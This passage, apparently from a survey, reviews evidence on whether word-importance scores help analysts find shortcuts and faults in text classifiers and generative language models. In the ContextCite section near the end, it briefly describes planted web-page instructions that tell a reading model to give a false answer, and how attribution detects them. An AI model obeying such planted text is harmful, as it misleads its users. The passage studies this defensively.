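Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. The researchers compared the highlights of faulty and sound models on such images and concluded that the highlights would not alert anyone. Their figures are less clear, because the similarity for integrated gradients was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The highlights therefore did differ, but an analyst normally has only one model and can't see the difference. Highlights on an image without the tag also can't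 reveal the tag.

Integrated gradients also gave false alarms. When the tag was added to images for a model that ignored it, the similarity between the model's integrated gradients and the map of the tag was still between 0.41 and 0.77. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted might wrongly conclude that the model used it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw highlights from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Others saw scores for concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

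| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlights | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that no method worked without a warning, because none led people to reject the faulty model. Even with a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected it. This conclusion slightly understates the effect of the highlights, which apparently raised some doubt even without a warning. People who saw them rated the faulty model 3, while people who saw no explanation rated it 4, a difference the paper marks as significant. But a rating doesn't show whether anyone had found the shortcut, which a developer needs to know about before fixing it.

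*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to measure how well different kinds of explanation could do this. Whether a person would notice the shortcut is a separate question, because highlights can contain the information even if nobody reads them correctly.

These image results apply only partly to text. A planted word resembles the hospital tag, because both are visible and occupy one place in the input. A classifier that relies on a review's length or on the overlap between two sentences is more like the one that relied on blur, because no single word is responsible. With text, an analyst can also add up the scores for each word in the vocabulary and look at the top of the list, but there is no comparable list of everything that might appear in a photograph. The image results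 may therefore underestimate how well people can spot single-word shortcuts.

The closest result for text is the test in which graduate students using integrated gradients found fewer than a third of the planted words. Their task was easier than a developer's because they knew there was something to find, though not what it was.

### Misreading the colours

Readers also have to judge how strongly a word is coloured. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) asked 50 crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each of 150 short sentences from reviews had been to the model. The colours were random. If people judged importance by colour alone, nothing else about the word should have affected the ratings.

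The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each possible influence, such as colour or word length, while allowing for people who give high ratings to everything. Colour had by far the largest effect. For a given colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be due to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Ratings were also lower in longer sentences, and they rose during the session.

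Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, and again with 60 people who saw real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but a word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German one. The length effect could matter in debugging. Some of the words that triggered errors in the table system were as short as "at" and "not", and a reader might underrate such a word even when its colour is strong.

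How important a word seems to readers also depends on how its neighbours are coloured. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowd workers to rate the importance of words in randomly coloured Wikipedia sentences. In a phrase such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. A strongly coloured neighbour that did not form a phrase with the word made it seem less important by comparison.

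With real SHAP scores, the main effects came from neighbours on the right instead of the left. Neighbours affect how people read a word, but which side matters more isn't settled. Jacovi and colleagues call the study only a proof that such effects exist. A word's own colour again mattered far more than anything around it.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. One replaced the colours with a bar of the same width above each word, and the effect of word length disappeared. The other used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made those words lighter or darker. This removed the drift over the session but replaced the old effect of word length with a different one. Neither correction removed most of the other distortions. Analysts who work from a sorted list of numbers would avoid the problem of coloured areas, though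 these studies did not test one.

### Seeing what one expects to see

Some readers overrule the highlights with their own judgement. One worker in the first study gave a full stop highlighted in red only 3 out of 7, explaining that they were uncertain why a full stop would be important. Readers also rated words with strong positive or negative sentiment higher than neutral words of the same colour, although this effect did not recur with integrated gradients. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people replace the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier one of what would matter to them.

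This habit could mislead an analyst in two ways. If "dreadful" is highlighted in a negative review, the model seems to work as it should, and the analyst may stop looking. If a full stop or a name is highlighted, the analyst may call it noise or invent a good reason for it. For example, "Charles" pushed one model towards a yes-or-no answer, and an analyst could easily decide that questions about people often call for one. Such explanations are sometimes correct, because there may be a good reason for a model to use a word that looks irrelevant.

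It is a mistake to stop checking once a highlight looks plausible, even if the reader understands that highlight perfectly. Suppose a classifier relies on a name that appears in 0.3% of reviews, as one of the planted names did. The chance of seeing the name at least once in n random reviews is 1 − 0.997ⁿ, which is 26% for 100 reviews and 95% for 1,000. An analyst who reads 100 reviews, finds the highlights sensible and declares the model sound will probably never have seen the name.

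The rating studies show that people mix in their own opinions when they interpret highlighted words. The studies did not measure how often this makes an analyst miss a fault, because the participants were not looking for faults.

Making explanations easier to accept could make the problem worse. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model explain a classifier's verdicts using the cues those people had mentioned. In a comparison with 166 participants, the written explanations scored higher than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust, among other measures. But readers would probably like an explanation built from their own ideas whether or not the classifier used those cues, so the ratings can't show whether anyone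 understood the classifier better.

### Would a trained analyst do better?

Defenders of word-importance scores can reply that these findings don't describe a competent analyst, who scores many inputs and tests every guess, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did. A crowd worker who sees one text at a time lacks that analyst's training and evidence.

The evidence on this reply is limited. The hotel-review workers could test their guesses, and they made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for roughly 225 versions of the texts. But they were not trained analysts, and they had three minutes per review. Adebayo and colleagues recruited experienced people, including 30 machine learning researchers and 21 practitioners, but they report the results for all 200 participants together. Kaur and colleagues found that experts trust explanations too much, which is a reason for caution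 but doesn't show how well experts debug a model.

Some recent work replaces the human participants with language models, which are cheaper. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted how another model would answer altered questions. Among explanations based on importance scores, those that gave the most influential sentence improved its predictions most. Rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose added very little. Whole sentences might help people too, but people could differ from a language model here. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict answers without using the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation was useful.

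Newer systems can also produce highlights that would mislead a careful reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined cases in which a model copied the correct answer from a supplied text but none of the five highest-scoring pieces of text matched that answer. In about half of these failures on one dataset, and a third on another, the highlights fell on nearby names or descriptions. Because such highlights are on the right topic, a reader would have little reason to doubt them.

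### A study that would settle it

Researchers could plant different shortcuts in several current text classifiers and leave other copies clean. They would give these models to professional testers, with enough time to work as they normally do. All the testers could edit texts and see the model's answers. One group would get no scores, a second would get real scores, and a third would get scores computed from a different model, without being told. If the third group did as well as the second, the benefit would come from being prompted to run more tests rather than from the scores themselves.

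The researchers should first use other planted shortcuts to check that their scoring method works on these models. Otherwise, a poor result could come from the method rather than the participants. The researchers should also vary the warning, telling some participants exactly what to check, some only that a fault is possible, and some nothing.

Participants would have to name the pattern and supply a test that demonstrates it, because a low rating alone could be a lucky guess. Researchers could use the clean copies to measure how often people blame a sound model. Participants might also find real shortcuts that nobody planted. Researchers could check these with the procedure in *UNMASK* (2026), which removes a pattern from a text without changing the correct label and observes whether the prediction changes.

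To study confirmation bias, researchers could train some models to rely on a sensible word as well as the planted one, then record whether people stop looking once they have seen the sensible word.

The study would need more people than most of its predecessors. Let p₁ be the share of participants who find the fault without scores and p₂ the share who find it with them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

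n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If word-importance scores raised the share of people who find a model's fault from 30% to 50%, a study would need about 90 people per group to detect the difference, with each person examining one model. Having each person examine several models would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because someone who finds one fault is more likely to find the next.

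## Do word scores add anything to testing the model directly?

Even when word scores look convincing, an analyst who suspects a fault still has to change some inputs and watch the outputs. So perhaps the analyst could skip the scores and start with these tests. If a model classifies a tweet differently when "Cuba" is replaced with "Canada", something is wrong, and the analyst can see this without a baseline, an axiom or access to the network. The three researchers who introduced LIME in 2016 later helped build two testing tools that don't use word scores.

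### A list of things to test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method they adapted from software engineering. The tester draws up a table. Its rows are things a model should be able to handle, such as negation, names, typing errors and the order of events, and its columns are three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What should happen | Example | Failures |
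|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gives a known right answer | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | The answer stays the same | A place name in a tweet changes | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | The answer doesn't move the wrong way | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

The failure rates are for Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019. Testers get enough examples by writing templates with gaps for a negation, a verb and a noun, which a program fills with every combination from lists of words. Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled texts, because the tester only compares the outputs before and after a change to the text.

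Such tests can reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. The researchers compared a copy of BERT that recognised duplicate questions with 91.1% accuracy and a copy of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, that did so with 91.3% accuracy. They tested both on pairs such as "What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent?" and the same question with "after" instead of "before". BERT wrongly called every pair duplicates, while RoBERTa got them all right.

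In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as practitioners without it. The team responsible for a commercial sentiment model also used it to find new bugs, even though they had already tested the model extensively. Word scores may well help an analyst find more faults than they would with no aid, but a list of things to test does too, so scores should be judged by whether they help more than such a list.

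### Letting a program search for the tests

A checklist still depends on what the tester thinks of. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had a program search for tests instead. It translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back again to get paraphrases, then looks for ones that change the model's answer. To judge whether a paraphrase x′ keeps the meaning of the sentence x, it calculates

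S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

where P is the probability of getting a given sentence back from the translations. A sentence with many good paraphrases has to share its probability among them. Dividing by the probability of getting the original back makes such sentences comparable with those that have few.

When a paraphrase changes the answer, the program turns the difference in wording into search-and-replace rules. It discards rules that often change the meaning and chooses a set that causes mistakes on as many inputs as possible. One rule, for a system that answers questions about photographs, replaced "color" with "colour" and made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong. The system answered that a tray was pink when the question used the American spelling and green when it used the British one.

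The researchers compared this search with 26 people who had taken at least a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Each person tried out changes while watching the model's answers, then chose up to ten rules to cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning. Then they reviewed 20 of the program's rules and accepted those that preserved the meaning. The researchers counted at most ten of the accepted rules.

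| | Questions about photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers changed by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Changed by the program's rules that they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Changed by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent checking the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The times exclude the program's running time, and a quarter of an hour is short for a job that might take a professional days. Still, experts who could query the model freely missed most of the damage that simple rules could do. This is good evidence that testers need help deciding what to try. It doesn't show whether word scores would help, because nobody in the experiment had them.

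Scores would not have helped with every fault. A highlight on "color" in a question about colour looks sensible, but it can't show that the spelling "colour" would cause trouble, since that word isn't in the question. Ribeiro and colleagues note that explaining predictions provides no way to detect oversensitivity, where the answer changes although the meaning hasn't. Their own search looks only for answers that change, so it can't find overstability, where the answer stays the same when it should change.

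They also repaired the models without using word scores, by applying the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retraining on the enlarged set. Mistakes on inputs altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for photographs and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews, and ordinary accuracy changed little.

### Which test to run first

Defenders of word scores can reply that nobody has time to run every test. In a 20-word text with ten possible replacements for each word, there are 200 ways to change one word and 19,000 ways to change two. An analyst could use scores to decide where to begin. This seems to have worked in 2018, when phrases made of high-scoring words did far more damage than the control phrases.

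Chen and Besenk (2026) examined this reply with current tools in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between outputs, for example that rewording a text leaves its label unchanged, and so doesn't need to know the right label. The researchers trained small models, of up to about 500 million parameters, to classify film reviews, news articles and problem reports from the software site GitHub. They count four models, but two are versions of the same Qwen model, one answering through an added classifying layer and the other in written text.

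The study tested 20 configurations, each pairing one of four ways of choosing a word with one of five ways of editing the text. The program chose words by integrated gradients, occlusion or attention, or at random. In two of the edits, a language model rewrote the text, either to weaken the chosen word, for example by turning "superb" into "good", or to work in a distracting word. The other three edits followed fixed rules: delete the chosen word, insert a distracting word at the beginning, or insert one at a random position.

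An edit counted as a verified failure if it changed the model's label and passed two automatic checks. A separate model had to judge that the original and edited texts implied each other, and the edit could not make the text much less natural. Deleting the highest-scoring word from film reviews changed the label given by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the edits both changed the label and passed the checks.

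In the headline result, explanation-guided testing produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as heuristic edits. That figure matches the ratio of the average for the two language-model edits with words chosen by occlusion (3.70%) to the average for the three rule-based edits (1.61%). But the two groups differ in how the program edited the text as well as in how it chose the word. With randomly chosen words, the language model's edits still averaged 3.29%, or 2.04 times the rule-based figure, so most of the improvement came from better rewriting and not from the scores.

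To isolate the scores, we have to hold the edit fixed. These averages, calculated from the full results, cover the 12 combinations of model and dataset:

| Verified failures per 100 edited texts | Words chosen by occlusion | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Language model weakens the word | 4.63 | 3.91 |
| Program deletes the word | 1.70 | 1.26 |
| Language model adds a distracting word | 2.76 | 2.67 |
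| Program adds one at the beginning | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| Program adds one at a random position | 1.12 | 1.17 |

Scores help when the edit changes a word that is already in the text. When the language model does the rewriting, 1,000 edited texts would yield about 46 failures if the words are chosen by score and about 39 if they are chosen at random. The advantage is modest, but it appears in 11 of the 12 combinations. When the edit adds a word, the scores make almost no difference.

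The gap is probably small because the word that most affects the model's prediction is often the word that should affect it most. Removing "boring" from a bad review is likely to change both the prediction and the review's meaning, and the checks reject edits that change the meaning.

Occlusion guided the edits best, but an occlusion score is itself the result of a behavioural test with one word masked. The study therefore partly shows that quick tests help in choosing slower ones. Scoring a 20-word text this way takes about 20 extra runs, which a tester could use to try other edits, and the failure rates don't account for them. The extra runs may still be worthwhile, since the language model needed about 4.7 seconds to write and check each edit, and a few runs of a small classifier take little time by comparison.

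Some of the apparent failures may be correct answers, because an edit can change which label is right. One of the paper's examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which a model could reasonably call negative. However, people who judged a sample of edits agreed that the original label still applied in 94.7% of those that passed the check on meaning.

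The individual shortcuts are more persuasive evidence for word scores than the averages are. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed DistilBERT's prediction. BART, another model, misclassified GitHub reports that lacked the word "bug", even when they contained an obvious error message. CheckList's headings might lead a tester to swap the names of people and places, but probably not to delete the name of a news agency. Choosing words at random would sometimes pick "(AFP)" too, so the scores here just make such discoveries somewhat more frequent.

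### Patterns that a language model proposes

Without using word scores, *UNMASK* has GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, both suggest what to test and write the tests. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example whether the second of two sentences contains a word like "no" or "never". Unlike rules extracted from word scores, these patterns start as guesses about the data, and evidence about the model comes later.

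The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. The program removed duplicates and faulty code, leaving 172. A statistical filter then selected ten that correlated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.

The filter measures this association with an odds ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs with a negative word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 300 of the 900 other pairs. The odds of contradiction are 60/40 = 1.5 with the word and 300/600 = 0.5 without it, so the odds ratio is 3. The actual odds ratio for negative words was 2.86.

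An odds ratio measures an association in the data, but the model may not have learned it. A model trained on these pairs might call any pair with "never" a contradiction, or it might compare what the two sentences claim. The odds ratio would be the same either way. The model might not learn the association because it is too rare, or because it usually appears alongside better evidence.

To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. The pattern counts as confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically reliable. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The largest effect came from removing the overlap in sentence pairs that share more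 than two words, which lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points.

A pattern can correlate with a label without a model relying on it. The best evidence is the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, which learned from the same data. One pattern combined a word like "is" or "are" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. Removing it lowered BERT's probability for "contradicts" by about 7 points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's.

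The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed for both models, but this failure is weaker evidence because the test was too small to tell whether the pattern's effect was real. The researchers had only 27 usable edits for it, and its average effect of 7.4 points was about as large as that of some confirmed patterns. For the confirmed patterns, an edit that removes one often removes others too, so each measured effect is an upper limit on what that pattern does alone.

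On film reviews, the researchers could test five patterns on one dataset and eight on another, using a single trained copy of BERT for each dataset, and the procedure confirmed none of them. They take this as the correct result, because words like "terrible" are legitimate evidence of a bad review. BERT may still rely on "terrible", however, because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment by expressing the same opinion in other words, which BERT evidently understood too. It may also have shortcuts in reviews that these tests missed. None of the selected patterns concerned numerical ratings such as "3 out of 10", which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found could change many of a sentiment model's predictions.

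### Patterns that word scores propose

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used word scores to list the words that a model may be wrongly relying on. They scored each word by how much attention BERT gave it when making a prediction, averaged the scores over a dataset and lowered them for rare words, which can score high by chance.

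A high average score can reflect either a shortcut or a good reason, so the researchers applied the same model to a second dataset and compared the scores. Suppose "Spielberg" scores 0.9 on film reviews and 0.1 on restaurant reviews, while "great" scores 0.9 on both. The difference of 0.8 makes "Spielberg" a suspected shortcut, while "great" shows no difference. But "delicious" would look equally suspicious on restaurant reviews, even though it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive.

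The last step is therefore to test the model directly. A program replaces each suspect word with words of similar meaning and measures how far accuracy falls. If the model has learned what "delicious" means, it should also handle a synonym. In one review of a bread container, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive, which suggests that the model had attached a sentiment to "bread".

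Both steps can go wrong. If film and restaurant reviews both contain ratings, a number can score high on both datasets and pass as a good reason. *UNMASK* similarly objects that when the labels in both datasets were collected the same way, a shortcut usually appears in the comparison data too. The synonym test can also mistake a legitimate word for a shortcut. For example, "color" would fail the test if the system didn't understand "colour". And "keep loaf I made fresh" is ungrammatical, which may partly explain the change in the prediction.

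Word scores and language models are likely to point to different possible weaknesses. Scores come from the model under test, so they could flag an obscure name that GPT-4o would never propose. GPT-4o can propose patterns that scores easily miss, such as word overlap or sentence length. The *UNMASK* experiments compared GPT-4o's proposals with lists of words statistically associated with toxic comments. The top ten words were all insults, while GPT-4o's patterns included terms for six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset tracks. The comparison did not include word scores, so it doesn't show whether they work better than GPT-4o's proposals.

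### What the analyst still has to do

Even when programs propose and test the patterns, someone still has to decide which are faults, because the test for reliance doesn't distinguish faulty patterns from sound ones. On toxic comments, *UNMASK* confirmed that BERT relied on mentions of race and religion, which is a serious problem. It also confirmed that BERT relied on words like "idiot" and "stupid", which had the largest effect of all and are good reasons to call a comment toxic.

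People also have to check the edits. A reviewer checked 100 of the rewritten texts from *UNMASK* and found that 94 kept the correct label. Most of the errors were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". The need for checking varies a lot between tasks. In the 2018 experiment, the experts accepted on average fewer than nine of the program's 20 rules for photographs but more than 17 for film reviews. Checking rules still took them less time than inventing rules and gave much better results.

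Word scores might be more useful after a program has found the errors, because the analyst then has a specific question to answer with them. *iSEA* (2022) describes an interactive tool that finds words associated with unusually high error rates. It then displays SHAP scores for the texts containing those words, to help the analyst judge whether a word contributes to the errors or only appears alongside their cause. The analyst can test that judgement by defining further groups of texts. This approach requires labelled texts, and it will miss a shortcut that gives the right answers on them. The evaluation consisted of two hypothetical scenarios and interviews with three experts, so it provides little evidence that the scores helped.

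### The same hour with and without scores

None of these studies compares analysts who had word scores with analysts who spent the same amount of time without them. The 2018 experiment timed people and counted the mistakes they found, but it tested a paraphrase search rather than word scores. Chen and Besenk separated the effect of the scores from the effect of the rewriting, but they used a program in place of an analyst.

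The trial proposed earlier, with professional testers and planted shortcuts, could fill this gap if every tester also had the same checklist and one hour, including any time spent computing and reading scores. The researchers should count distinct faults instead of failed inputs, because reliance on "(AFP)" is one fault however many headlines it affects. Another group should spend the hour checking patterns that a language model proposes, since that is now a realistic alternative. If that group found all the faults that the testers with scores found, and more, there would be little reason to compute scores for this purpose. If the two groups found different faults, a team with limited time would want to know how many faults to expect per hour from each method.

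## Does the method carry over to models that generate text?

Most of the models described so far gave a short answer, such as a label or a few words from a passage. Chatbots write long texts one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and adds it to the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. A paragraph can involve a hundred predictions, so the analyst has to decide which ones to explain and whether the explanation can include words the model itself wrote.

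### One prompt, three questions

Nguyen gives the example of a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir." An analyst could use occlusion here and measure how far the log-probability of the output falls. But which output? It could be the word "noir", the preference for "noir" over "blanc" (white), or the whole French sentence. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

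| Words removed | "noir" | "noir" rather than "blanc" | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate to French" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| "black" | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| "Le chien est" | 7.0 | 1.0 | not scored |

When the analyst explains the prediction of "noir" alone, the words the model has already generated, "Le chien est", score highest. Without them, the model would predict the start of a sentence, so "noir" becomes very unlikely. "Blanc" becomes unlikely too, so most of this effect cancels when the analyst instead explains why the model produced "noir" rather than "blanc", and "black" scores highest.

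The instruction to translate hardly matters in those two columns, because three French words already show which language to use. It matters most in the column for the whole sentence, because without it the model probably would not have started in French. For that column, the analyst keeps the French words fixed and scores only the prompt.

All three sets of scores are correct. A developer who knows which word the model should have written will usually want the middle column.

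### What a set of scores should state

To make clear which question a set of scores answers, Nguyen asks the analyst to state five things, which together make up an "Attribution Contract". For the "noir" column they would be:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The number to explain | The log-probability of "noir" |
| What the analyst holds fixed | Nothing |
| The output to explain | The word "noir" |
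| How the model generates text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Which features can receive a score | The prompt and the French words already written |

Leaving these out can lead a developer to look for the wrong fault. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the developer scores all the text that came before it. The summary's own earlier words get most of the credit, so the developer concludes that the source document played no part. But the scores only show which words made the next one predictable. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the invented fact, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

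Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a small model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own words received 29% of the credit, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting markers. When Nguyen held the model's words fixed, only 56% of the five top-scoring prompt tokens stayed the same on average. Explaining a token's probability instead of its logit also reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

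The completeness check can also fail on such models. The model tested was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and the scores miss these jumps because they are computed from slopes. With 20 points on the path, the median gap between the scores' total and the true change in output was 56%. It was 121% with 50 points and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 points.

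Adding more points, the usual remedy, therefore doesn't work reliably here. But when Nguyen deleted words in order of score, the rankings still beat random ones on 91% of the predicted tokens, so a failed check isn't a good reason to discard a ranking. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and credit could be split quite differently in a long reply.

### Scoring parts of a long prompt

Scoring every token of a long document would take a lot of computation, and the result would be hard to read. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, has had an interface for generated text since 2023. It lets the analyst divide a prompt into segments, such as a person's name, a city and a job, and can replace one segment at a time and record how the log-probability of a chosen reply changes. This might show, for example, that a story about someone's hobbies depends more on the name than on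 the job. Nguyen notes that such tools usually explain one next token and count the model's own earlier words as inputs, so the analyst should check these settings before drawing conclusions about the prompt.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the idea behind LIME to long documents. A user gives a model a question and some text to draw on, called the context, and wants to know which sentences led to a statement in the reply. ContextCite makes at least 32 copies of the context, deleting each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability p of the original statement, keeping the earlier part of the reply fixed. Then it fits a linear formula:

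log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if the copy kept sentence i and 0 if it didn't, and wᵢ becomes the sentence's score. The method converts p first because a linear formula can give any number, while p has to stay between 0 and 1.

A context with 98 sentences has far too many weights to determine from 32 copies. ContextCite therefore uses the lasso, a fitting method that penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the statement.

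Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on the gradient norm, attention, similarity of meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so here too a method that worked on one model did not necessarily work on another. Both tests favour ContextCite because it learns from random deletions, but it is only meant to predict the effects of deletion.

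Random deletion can also detect two sentences that state the same fact, while occlusion misses them when either is enough. A plain linear fit to the probabilities would give each sentence a score of 1/2, because half the copies without one sentence also lack the other. But like integrated gradients, it would give the same scores if the model needed both sentences, so the analyst still has to delete them separately and together to tell the two cases apart.

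The best evidence that ContextCite can expose a problem comes from tests with planted instructions. An attacker can hide a sentence in a web page that tells any model reading the page to give a false answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten and program-optimised attacks. But text that takes over an entire reply is easy to find, and some sentence scores highest even when there is no attack, so a person still has to read that sentence and decide whether it is one.

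### What has followed ContextCite

*SelfCite* (2025) tested ContextCite on a benchmark of citations to long documents. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, ContextCite had an average F1 of 64.3 with 32 copies and 68.9 with 256, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet. This is a good result for a small model, but the benchmark rewards citing sentences that support the statement. Someone debugging a false statement needs to find the sentence that the model misread, which doesn't support it.

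*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduced the computation needed with a method called AT2. It learns a weight for each attention head, then scores a sentence by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, because AT2 learns from 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new reply takes less than half as long as one run. AT2 did about as well as the ContextCite procedure with many copies, even on a version of Phi where averaged attention did poorly. However, the analyst needs access to the model's internal attention weights.

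Comparing methods on generated text is difficult. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the scores can be spread very differently from one generated token to the next. A test that removes words in proportion to their scores may remove much more of the text for one method than for another. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

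### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 3 apples. She buys 4 more. How many does she have?" and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" before answering "7". If the analyst removes the first sentence of the prompt but keeps the sum, the answer will probably still be 7, so the sentence gets a score near zero. If the model has to write the steps again without that sentence, it can't work out the answer. An analyst who sees only the first result could conclude that the model ignored the question.

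In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It scores how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it, changes negative scores to zero and scales the rest so they add up to 1. It then follows the influence back to the prompt. Suppose the answer gets 0.9 of its influence from the sum and 0.1 directly from the second sentence, and the sum gets half of its influence from each sentence. The first sentence's share is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the second's is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Counting only direct influence would give 0 and 0.1.

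For longer chains, let A be the table of direct influences. A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on. The total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forwards through the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured coverage, the share of the necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, and the average gain across all 20 was 40%. It also did better in every deletion test they report. But the highest coverage was only 0.635, and with integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B it was about 0.15 with or without CAGE. Following influence through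 the text can't make up for poor scores at each step. CAGE also discards negative scores, which hides words that counted against the answer, and Walker and Ewetz don't compare it with ContextCite.

AT2 can score the reasoning steps themselves, and the AT2 paper tests this on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The scores help a developer see which step the answer relied on, but they don't explain how the model came to write that step.

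### Have the scores found real faults?

There are few published cases from 2025 and 2026. In the most thorough, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined failures on tests of instruction-following, long tasks for AI assistants, mathematics and programming. They looked for the first wrong token in each reply and a better alternative, then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits.

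In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, but a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma where it could have written "and". The word "commas" in the instruction counted strongly against the comma in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, as it should have, but not in the smaller model. In another case, a small model wrote code that went wrong when the first of two numbers was larger. The scores showed that the model had given too much weight to an irrelevant "(a" in the prompt.

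For three of the four tests, the word scores alone revealed a reason for most of the failures the researchers analysed. Mathematical errors were harder to explain. One model had to continue the decimal 1.4 in a calculation of 1.0175²⁰ and wrote 0 instead of 1. Neither the word scores nor a map of how influence moved between the model's layers explained the error.

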